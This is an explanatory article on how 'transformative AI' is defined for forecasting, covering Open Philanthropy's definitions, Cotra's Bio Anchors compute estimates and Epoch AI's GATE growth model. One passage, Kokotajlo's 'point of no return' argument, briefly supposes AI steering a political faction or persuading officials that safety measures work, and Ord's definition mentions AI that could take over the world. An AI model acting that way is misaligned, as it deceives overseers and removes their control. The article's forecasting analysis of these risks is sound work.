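# Defining "transformative AI" for forecasting: Open Philanthropy, Bio Anchors and Epoch AI

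## What Open Philanthropy means by transformative AI

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that causes a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that made the risks of advanced AI a priority in 2016 and wanted a name for the kind of AI it had in mind. The definition is based on AI's effect on the world, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind.

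Nobody can check a forecast against that definition directly, because no statistic measures how far a civilization has changed. Forecasters therefore operationalize the term, replacing the vague claim with a measurable one so that people can later judge whether the forecast was right. They usually measure a proxy, a quantity they expect to move together with the thing that matters. The main proxies for transformative AI are the growth rate of the world economy, the computation used to train a model, and scores on tests. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, uses the first two, and the research institute Epoch AI has worked with all three.

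Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the new name better fits a funder and adviser that works with many donors. The documents that define transformative AI predate the change.

### Why a funder defined AI by its effects

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained the term from a funder's point of view. He wanted to know how many people any given cause affects and how deeply. The organization also practices "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures in exchange for a few very large successes, so its staff consider a cause's most extreme outcomes even when those are unlikely. In US policy, the extreme cases they had discussed were worth hundreds of billions of dollars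 a year. For AI, Karnofsky started with a bigger question, asking which developments in history were the most significant and whether AI could compare with them. He thought most causes could not. He put aside debates about whether machines are conscious or have emotions, since they have little bearing on that question.

Size alone doesn't justify a grant, though. A funder also needs some idea of how likely the event is and how soon it might happen, and a probability is only clear if the event is clearly defined. A single outcome can't show that a 10% forecast was wrong, but a critic can check whether about one in ten of many such forecasts came true. That check only works if people who disagree about AI would still agree on which events had happened.

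### Two definitions

Karnofsky's Definition #1, offered "roughly and conceptually", compares the impact of transformative AI to that of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Because this leaves so much to judgment, he added Definition #2, under which AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions.

Under one criterion, AI systems qualify if they could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky did not expect AI to work alone in practice, but included the "unaided" condition to distinguish such systems from the AI of 2016. A forecast that uses this criterion can only be settled in hindsight. The AI might exist in 2030 and the technology in 2040, and people might still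 dispute the credit a century later. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) points out that scholars still disagree about how much the steam engine by itself contributed to the industrial revolution.

The description based on jobs comes much closer to being testable. AI qualifies if it can perform the tasks that made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over 50% of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. This sets a numerical threshold and a cost limit, and Karnofsky froze the list of tasks at 2016 so the target doesn't move as people change occupations. But AI could meet the jobs and wages thresholds years apart, because poorly paid farm work accounts for a larger share of jobs than of wages, while the reverse is true of office work in rich countries. Testing the condition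 would also require trials across a great many occupations (later tests of paid work try this on a small sample). Because the condition concerns ability, a system would qualify even if employers were slow to adopt it or the law forbade it.

The remaining category in Definition #2 is technology with AI at its center, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons. It qualifies if it becomes the most significant driver of a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is the same test as Definition #1, except that it also requires showing that AI was the main cause. Karnofsky said that whether a leap in surveillance counted would depend on the details.

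Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, licensing laws might keep an AI able to do most of the jobs of 2016 out of use for decades, which would satisfy Definition #2 but leave the world much as it was. Or AI tools might speed up human researchers enough to bring about a new industrial revolution, even though the tools could never do the research alone. That would satisfy Definition #1 but arguably none of the three descriptions in Definition #2. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting Definition #2 would quite likely meet Definition #1, and he used the more detailed Definition #2 for forecasting. The first operationalization of the term therefore relied on a guess that AI with the measurable capabilities would also transform the world.

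### Other names for advanced AI

The older terms measure AI against human abilities. Karnofsky quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Wikipedia at the time defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence meant AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

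Karnofsky intended transformative AI to be mostly looser than any of these. A machine that met one of the older standards would probably pass the jobs test too, but a system might pass that test without meeting them if it were far better than people in a few fields and very poor in others. One of Karnofsky's examples is AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. If there are more ways to reach transformative AI than to reach AGI, a forecaster should expect transformative AI no later than AGI, and probably sooner.

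### How large a change

In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the organization, reported that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it. They had heard consultants and conference speakers talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller than what Open Philanthropy had in mind.

Muehlhauser replied with a chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other it shows, including those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. The chart leaves out the agricultural revolution because it mostly happened before recorded history. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list physical health, economic well-being,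 energy capture and technological empowerment among the trends that changed course with the first industrial revolution.

The chart shows what order of magnitude Open Philanthropy meant, but it doesn't give a threshold, so readers still have to decide how close to the industrial revolution is close enough. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone made the same complaint about four published definitions of transformative AI, and proposed splitting the term into three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change one domain in a practically irreversible way, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would bring change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and is the only level Open Philanthropy's definition covers. These levels would clear up a lot of confusion in conversation,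 but they help forecasters less, because the top level still depends on "radical changes" in measures of progress and gives no figure for them.

Muehlhauser added in a footnote that Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" such an impact within the next few decades, even if the impact itself came later. Similarly, the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them had not yet happened. On that reading, ordinary economic statistics at the end of the forecast period would be only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong.

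### The forecasts

In 2016, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more, and described that figure as moderately robust. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give a probability of at least 1%.

Karnofsky based little of this estimate on data. In a 2014 survey of AI researchers, the median answer put a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2024, and the mean answer put it at 2034, but Karnofsky suspected that the respondents were answering off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three technical advisors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were trying to list the core unsolved problems in AI. The list did not look especially long, and none of the problems clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three were close friends and not a representative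 sample, and that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the likelihood.

To show that 10% was a meaningful probability, Karnofsky compared it with his forecasts for other events. He gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years. The comparison also suggests a problem he may not have intended to raise, which is that his AI forecast is harder to check than the meat forecast, which can be checked against sales figures.

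Karnofsky's 2021 essay series, *Most Important Century*, defined transformative AI more loosely still, as AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future". But one of the essays, *Forecasting transformative AI*, narrowed the target to a kind of system he called PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. This is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. For example, it would have to learn a science from teachers and textbooks as well as a person can, then advance the field by asking questions, running analyses and writing papers. Karnofsky now gave more than a 10% chance of something close enough to PASTA by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

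PASTA closely resembles the 2016 science description but drops the requirement that later generations assign credit. This is an improvement, since one could in principle test a system for it on the day it appears. Its weakness is that it sets no amount for "speed up". Research might go from 90% automated to 99% over many years while growth stays at familiar rates. Karnofsky answered that beyond some degree of automation, science would move faster than it ever has, because better AI would help to produce better AI. He did not think this was self-evident or that the series had tightly proven it.

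### Has it already happened?

One reader of the 2021 series suggested in a long comment that ordinary software may already have met the definition. The world economy almost tripled between about 1760 and 1840, the conventional dates of the industrial revolution, and grew roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Those increases equal annual growth of about 1.4% and 4.3%, respectively. The later period also saw one superpower fall and another rise. If the definition depends on the size of the economic change, the computer age easily meets it, and software was a necessary part of that change.

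A decent reply is that much of the growth had causes other than computers. By the estimates the reader used, the world economy more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, when very few workplaces had a computer. The growth economist Robert Solow later remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. But the IMF (2025), which recalls the remark, adds that the first industrial revolution was also slow to produce gains. Weak figures in the early decades therefore don't rule out that a technology is transformative.

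A better reply is that Open Philanthropy cared about a break in the growth trend. *The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) classes the digital computer with electricity as a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads into many uses across the economy, and gives the Neolithic and industrial revolutions as examples of deeper change. On this view, the computer age continued a pattern of growth that the industrial revolution had started. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser probably had a break in the trend in mind, but Definition #1 does not require one. A forecaster who wants to rely on this reading has to add a rule about trends, as Cotra did by specifying a tenfold acceleration in world growth.

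The word "precipitates" creates another problem. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical case in which the AI of 2026 sets off the great transition, although the AI of 2025 was already capable of it. Whether transformative AI existed in 2025 then depends on facts about the world as well as on the system. The post adds that some forecasters expect today's AI to be transformative eventually, so under some definitions they believe transformative AI is already here.

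Karnofsky largely agreed with the reader. He replied that the term was quite vague and not something one could just hand to superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. He still thought it pointed at something important, and he had not seen a better way to do that. The reader answered that the series was nonetheless devoted to forecasting the year in which transformative AI arrives. Nobody can score that forecast without being able to say what would count, and a claim such as "more than 10% by 2036" should carry that warning.

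The reader is right about scoring, but a forecast can be useful to someone who will never score it. The philosopher Toby Ord has since made that case in *Broad Timelines* (2026), where he compares such terms to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning their route from the valley are wise to pack ropes for the cloud, even though none of them will be able to name the step at which they entered it. Such a term becomes less useful as the thing it describes gets closer, and Ord thinks AGI is already "a bit misty". His own version of transformative AI is AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

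A commenter told Ord, much as the reader had told Karnofsky, that these milestones were vague and could be reached at different times. Ord agreed, but he would not replace them with a more precise one, such as the year in which AI can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, because he wants to know by when the problem of controlling AI must be solved. If he forecast the date for remote jobs, he would still have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline. Much of the argument would also be about the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may keep because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, however capable AI becomes.

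## Measuring it by economic growth

Ord deliberately kept his term vague. Cotra (2020) wanted a number, so *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* keeps the comparison with the Industrial Revolution but expresses it as a growth rate.

Before 1700, gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, grew by roughly 0.1% a year. After 1850 it grew by about 1%. On these figures the Industrial Revolution made growth ten times faster, and Cotra required AI to be capable of another tenfold increase. The world economy now grows at 2–3% a year, so transformative AI must be able to raise growth to 20–30%.

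An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or about 3.8 years at 20% and 2.6 years at 30%. In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of an AI safety research podcast, Cotra described the standard as doubling the economy every two and a half years instead of every 25. That is extreme, since most economists consider even 6% annual growth implausible this century.

Ten is a reasonable round number, but the factor depends a lot on which years one compares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued against the whole approach in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, posted world output estimates under which growth was already about 0.27% a year in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. A rise from there to 1% is less than fourfold, which would put the bar at 7–11%. If one compares 0.1% with the recent average of about 3%, the rise is thirtyfold and the bar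 goes up to 60–90%.

Economic history also doesn't show when transformative growth would begin. David Roodman fitted a model to past world output in which growth keeps accelerating, and its median projection reaches infinite output in 2047. But *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which draws on several datasets of pre-modern growth, finds almost no evidence that the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend, so that acceleration may have been a one-off.

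### The condition in Cotra's definition

Cotra's definition requires growth to accelerate tenfold, assuming people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* leaves out this assumption when it restates her definition as AI that drives GWP to grow at about 20–30% a year.

With the condition, the definition depends on what AI could do, as Karnofsky's jobs test did. If regulators kept a capable system out of use and growth stayed at 3%, someone would have to estimate how fast the economy would have grown without the rules. Transformative AI could therefore have arrived even if growth were still 3%, though 25% growth would be strong evidence that it had.

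Bio Anchors also acknowledges in a footnote that AI could be transformative without literally changing GDP in this way. Karnofsky cited the footnote in his reply to the reader who had called the term vague. That reader had imagined the world economy growing at only 1% a year for another 150 years, which would make it about 4.4 times as large. Software could still bring about a qualitatively different future in that time, including a lasting change in which values shape the world. The footnote allows the definition to cover this case, but it also makes the growth figure an illustration rather than a requirement.

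### Epoch AI's 30% bar

Epoch AI uses the term "explosive growth" for growth in gross world product above 30% a year. Davidson used the same threshold when studying the question for Open Philanthropy, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* notes. The reasoning behind this threshold resembles Cotra's. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* reviews the arguments for and against expecting growth about ten times as fast as in today's frontier economies.

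The two thresholds would differ if world growth slowed. At 1.5%, a tenfold acceleration would mean only 15% growth, while Epoch's threshold would stay at 30%. Epoch's threshold also applies to actual growth, so anyone with the output statistics can check whether it has been met.

### How GATE gets from compute to growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, is a model that links two of the proxies, computation and growth, in a loop. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and algorithms. These increase effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since 2025, the model's base year. More effective compute lets AI do more of the tasks that people do now. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI.

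A technical paper of the same name, *GATE* (2025), gives the rule that links effective compute to automation. Call the effective compute behind the best AI system C, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), with a bonus for extra computation when the system runs. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and the share stays there until C reaches a threshold C₀. It reaches 100% when C equals T. In between, the share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of C:

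share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

The default T is 10^36.5 FLOP, a central estimate taken from Bio Anchors, and C₀ is about a million times smaller. Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore adds about 15 percentage points to the share. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and T is about 60 billion times larger. The paper treats both settings as very uncertain and lets users set T anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

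AI that can do half of all tasks won't necessarily double output, because the remaining tasks can limit total output, which economists call a Baumol effect. In GATE, the substitution parameter ρ sets how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Labour input is the average of (amount of each task)^ρ across all tasks, raised to the power 1/ρ. When ρ is negative, as in the default of −0.65, the scarce tasks dominate the result.

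To see how tight the bottleneck is, start with people spread evenly over all tasks, so that labour input equals 1. Now let AI supply unlimited labour for a share f of the tasks. Because ρ is negative, an unlimited amount raised to the power ρ is zero, and the automated tasks drop out of the average. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1/(1 − f) times as many workers as before. Labour input is then

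[(1 − f) × (1 − f)^(−ρ)]^(1/ρ) = (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

When ρ is −0.65, the exponent is about −2.54. The table shows the resulting ceilings, the ceilings if workers can't change tasks at all, and the effective compute needed under the default settings.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective compute needed (FLOP) | Maximum labour input, workers move | Maximum labour input, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|
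| 30% | 10^31.8 | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 10^33.2 | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 10^34.5 | 21 times | 6.4 times |

These limits apply to the size of the economy's labour input, not to how fast it rises. If capital keeps pace, so that output also grows to 2.5 times its starting level, growth averages 20% a year over five years or about 3% a year over thirty. The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that any one new technology will raise growth by even one percentage point a year. *Could AI accelerate economic growth* quotes him and accepts that view for current AI, on the grounds that new technologies typically bring a one-time gain in output, after which growth returns to its normal rate. In GATE, growth stays high because the share of automated tasks keeps rising.

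The ceilings are also very sensitive to ρ. The paper gets −0.65 by averaging the values implied by the two ends of a range of published estimates, and it lets users choose any value from −5 to −0.2. At 70% automation, the ceiling is about 4 with a ρ of −5 and about 1,400 with a ρ of −0.2.

### What the model shows

Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, but that growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50–70% of them. An economy in which AI can do 40% of tasks might therefore meet the lower end of Cotra's range while falling short of Epoch's threshold. Under the default rule, moving from 30% of tasks to 50–70% takes between about 20 and 460 times as much effective compute. Two forecasters who agree about everything in the model could still give quite different dates for transformative AI if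 they use different growth thresholds.

Potlogea and Ho also tried adding three features to the model to slow growth. One makes investors uncertain how much AI will be able to automate, another keeps displaced workers from changing tasks, and the third reduces research spending because developers don't capture all of its benefits. With all three included, growth at 40% automation was 12%, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. The model still produced explosive growth, but only around full automation.

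The default run is hard to take literally. In it, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The recent average is about 3%. The world also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of everything it produces. The GATE paper estimates that actual spending on AI computing in 2024 was around $200 billion, less than a hundredth of that. Even the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners committed to the Stargate data centers is only 2% of the $25 trillion.

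Investment in the model is so high because full automation would let AI capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year, which makes it worth spending heavily to get there sooner. Potlogea and Ho weren't sure why real investors behave so differently. Adding investor uncertainty and the research discount only lowered investment in the model from 24% of GWP to about 15%. They took the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It seems at least as likely that investors doubt the model's premise that enough computation will eventually automate every task.

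Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions. That is the right way to read them, but it also means that an inaccurate figure for 2027 would be only weak evidence against the model.

### Critics of the model

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, recommended publication without hesitation and praised its treatment of hardware and software. His only real disagreement was with treating AI labour as something an economy accumulates, since he thought economies accumulate ideas, software and specialized equipment instead. He saw the fixed ρ as a significant limitation for later work to address. AI that does routine work today makes experienced staff more valuable, but later systems might replace or supervise them. He thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ changed over time or varied across the economy.

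Golub also questioned the "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who chooses all investment for everyone's benefit. Real companies ignore some of the good their research does for others and some of the harm, such as the risk of losing control of weapons, so it isn't obvious that they do too little AI research. He also wanted more discussion of new tasks. GATE's list of tasks never grows, but people might end up doing work that doesn't exist yet, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed.

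Other omissions have the opposite effect. GATE leaves out all technological progress outside AI, so AI scientists in the model never discover anything that makes the rest of the economy more productive. Some AI researchers consider GATE far too conservative for reasons like this. On the other hand, GATE lets AI replace manual workers without anyone building robots.

At the skeptical end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, or under 0.2 percentage points a year. Potlogea and Ho answered that they had added the bottlenecks skeptics usually mention to a standard economic model and still found large accelerations more often than not. They find it equally hard to justify putting the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99%. Trammell and Korinek (2023) lend this some support. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, they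 reviewed a range of economic models and found that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise the growth rate.

This is a decent answer to anyone who thinks bottlenecks rule out explosive growth, but it doesn't help much against someone who expects AI to take over few tasks. With 5% of tasks automated, the formula above gives a ceiling of only 1.14 times, regardless of investment. Much of the disagreement could be about the share of tasks automated, which GATE assumes eventually reaches 100%.

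AI could also speed up growth greatly and still fall far short of either bar. A RAND model covering 2025 to 2045 suggests that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Added to 3% growth, that would double output about every ten years, which would be astonishing by modern standards.

### What growth can miss

Even a tenfold acceleration in economic growth wouldn't by itself show that transformative AI had arrived, because growth has many causes. One reader wrote to Karnofsky to ask what we should conclude if growth rose tenfold while software's share of the economy stayed the same.

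Kokotajlo's objection is more serious for anyone who wants a forecast to help prevent a disaster. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays, so there's no strong reason to expect them at the same time.

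Kokotajlo gave several ways the point of no return could come before growth speeds up. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, test them, build factories and displace established competitors. Automating many jobs also requires AI that is cheaper than workers, whereas one system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to direct a political faction. Rival governments might keep their best AI off the market. AI might also persuade the people in charge that existing safety measures work. He accepted that growth could speed up first, which he took as further evidence that the two are only loosely connected.

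Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquests. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world growth only picked up around 1850. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual well before then. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. The argument about different delays does not depend on it. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than GWP, because growth would probably speed up there first.

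Cotra's condition answers part of this objection, since AI can qualify before anyone deploys it widely. But the objection still applies if the abilities needed to seize power are easier to develop than those needed to run an economy.

A change in growth also shows up late in output statistics. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which GWP doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, close to Cotra's lower figure, and observers would need most of those four years to be sure of it. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, the commenter imagined US output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven. Observers might not recognize a new era of growth until the end of the seven-year doubling, well after daily life had become strange.

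Another problem, raised by Philip Trammell, is that GDP measures prosperity well only under special conditions, including that everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they become. Those conditions seem least likely to hold when AI is changing what people can buy, so GDP growth could be a poor guide to how much better off people are.

### Using the strict definition to defend 2050

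A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum defended Bio Anchors, whose median date was around 2050, by pointing to its strict definition. Cotra had forecast AI that could make the world economy more than double within four years, and the commenter still considered 2050 reasonable for that specific development. The commenter gave a personal median of about 2045 and denied that events had falsified the report.

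The commenter has a point that expecting AI to match people at most intellectual work by 2030 doesn't contradict a forecast of 20–30% growth potential by 2050, unless one also thinks the first leads quickly to the second. But Cotra's condition allows for AI that people haven't yet put to full use, so the defense has to show that existing AI would fall short of that growth even if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Today's ordinary growth figures aren't enough. And if Kokotajlo is right, the point of no return could come much earlier than a growth milestone dated to 2045 or 2050.

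Cotra told Filan that she based her date on a stand-in, the time when someone could afford the computation to train a single model whose many copies would transform the economy. She didn't derive the date from a model of accelerating growth.

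## Measuring it by training compute: the Bio Anchors report

It is easier to forecast when a training run will happen than when world economic growth will change, because people have tracked the price of computation for decades. To use those price trends, Cotra had to replace transformative AI in the forecast with something that has a price. She did this in several steps, each of which could change the forecast date.

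### From transformative AI to a training bill

She first narrowed transformative AI to a single, widely copied model, which she called a transformative model. This probably makes her forecast date too late because, as she told Filan, developers might get the same effect sooner from a collection of specialized models and some ordinary programming. For a similar reason, Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report treats the date for one giant model as a "soft upper bound" on the date for transformative AI.

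To describe what the model could do, Cotra pictured a virtual worker that does anything a person can do remotely, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She thought this was enough for a transformative impact and slightly more than necessary, since a real system could make up for gaps with strengths elsewhere. Requiring more than necessary pushes the forecast date later. But if physical work holds the economy back, even excellent remote workers might not speed up growth tenfold, and then the forecast date would be too early.

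She used the human brain as a guide to estimate the computation needed to train such a worker, so her estimate could be too high or too low. Finally, she estimated the year in which someone could afford that much computation. This step tends to give too early a date, because a developer who can pay for the computation may still lack the data or simulated environments to train on. Filan also pointed out that a huge training run could take decades even on hardware somebody can afford. Cotra thought developers could avoid most of the delay by processing data in parallel, though she was unsure this would work for the training runs that needed the most computation.

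All these doubts mattered less to her than the amount of computation itself. Her estimate of that covers about 22 orders of magnitude.

### The six anchors

Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated how much computation it would take to match a working brain. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and matching each firing takes perhaps 1 to 10 FLOP. That gives around 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra raised this to 10^16 for a transformative model because, although such a model might need somewhat less ability than a brain, human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (cameras compared with eyes, for example).

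That is only the compute needed to run the model. Training takes far more, and Cotra used six biological anchors to guess how much. All the figures assume 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
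| Genome | Brain-sized model with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | More than evolution | 10% |

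These are Cotra's own figures. Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons and gives their medians as 10^32 and 10^37. Scott Alexander's blog review *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) has the same weights as Cotra.

The lifetime anchor, the simplest to calculate, is based on the computation a human brain performs by age 32. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP in that time. That is only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft, which cost about $1 million to train. Cotra thought the raw figure was far too low and multiplied it by about 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary.

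She had several reasons for raising it. AI systems need much more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. Babies may also start with knowledge that evolution built in, such as a rough sense of faces or physics. And a lifetime of learning is more like manufacturing a brain than running one. In the comparisons she used, human technology was 1,000 to 100,000 times worse than nature at manufacturing, but only 10 to 1,000 times worse in the energy needed to run.

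This brought the median to 10^27. Cotra then ruled out the possibility that AlphaStar's computation would have been enough, and reduced the probability of values up to 10^27, because companies would probably have paid for such a cheap and profitable system already. These changes raised the median to 10^28 and removed about 30% of the anchor's original probability.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time and that each had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm, running at about 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. She assigned the remaining 10% probability to the possibility that even this much compute wouldn't be enough, in which case she assumed that transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century.

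### Effective horizon length

The three neural-network anchors differ only in effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model needs before one can tell whether a change to it helped or hurt. Feedback is immediate for a language model predicting the next word, may take a whole game for a StarCraft player, and takes a lifetime for an animal under natural selection.

Cotra's formula is

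training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per "subjective second", the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon in subjective seconds. The rest of the formula, K × P^α, is the number of horizons of experience needed to train a model with P parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

Her central values are F = 10^16, P = 3 × 10^14, α = 0.8 and K = 1,700. Together, these give about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for every subjective second of horizon. The medians in the table differ somewhat because she combined whole ranges of values, but the main effect is that a horizon 1,000 times longer requires 1,000 times as much training compute.

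She argued for a long horizon because she thought a transformative model would need to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do, and evolution may have taken many generations of selection to produce that ability. One might have to watch two models learn a trade to tell which learns it faster. The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, because evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains.

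Cotra tested that idea with a smaller problem. If it were right, training a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to master new video games as quickly as people do should have cost only a few million dollars in 2020. Nobody had managed it, so she gave the genome anchor a low weight.

Cotra also had good reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, models can break a long decision into short pieces of reasoning, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, yet it beat human players at a game that typically lasts twenty. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and gave the most weight to the middle range.

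### When someone could afford it

Three trends make the required computation affordable over time. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the requirement every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, starting from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

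In 2040, for example, these trends would put spending at about $180 billion and computing power at 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar, for a total of 4.6 × 10^30 FLOP. Algorithmic progress would have halved the requirement every 2.5 years for twenty years, making that total equivalent to 256 times as much compute with 2020 methods, or about 10^33 FLOP. The largest training run would therefore exceed the short-horizon median but not the medium-horizon median.

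Averaging over the anchors gave about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. The curve flattens late in the century partly because she capped the trends. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, algorithmic progress stops after about 45 years and price declines stop after about 50, leaving only economic growth to fund larger runs.

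Assumptions other than the anchors also contribute to the spread in dates. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects Cotra's alternative forecasts, which have medians of 2040 on aggressive assumptions and 2090 on conservative ones. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036, the year in Karnofsky's original forecast, was 45% on the aggressive assumptions, 2% on the conservative ones and 18% in her best guess. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* used inputs supplied by forecasters in a tournament and found that most of the difference in results came from how fast prices fell and spending rose after 2025.

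### What happened after 2020

Alexander returned to the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who had compared the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, the author of a related 2023 model, with Epoch AI's data. The raw computation in the largest training runs had grown 3.6 times a year, and algorithms had become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute had therefore grown about 10.7 times a year, while Alexander put the expected rate at 3.6 times. (The long-run trends above multiply to only about 2.5, so the gap may be larger still.)

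Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on one study, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because a transformative task seemed harder to improve on than a narrow benchmark. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that rates of progress vary by a factor of ten from task to task, and frontier AI improved much faster than old image classifiers.

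The rate of algorithmic improvement mattered more than most of the arguments about brains because annual rates compound. After a decade, algorithms that improve 1.3 times a year are 14 times as efficient, while those that improve three times a year are about 59,000 times as efficient. That difference is larger than the gap between a short and a medium horizon.

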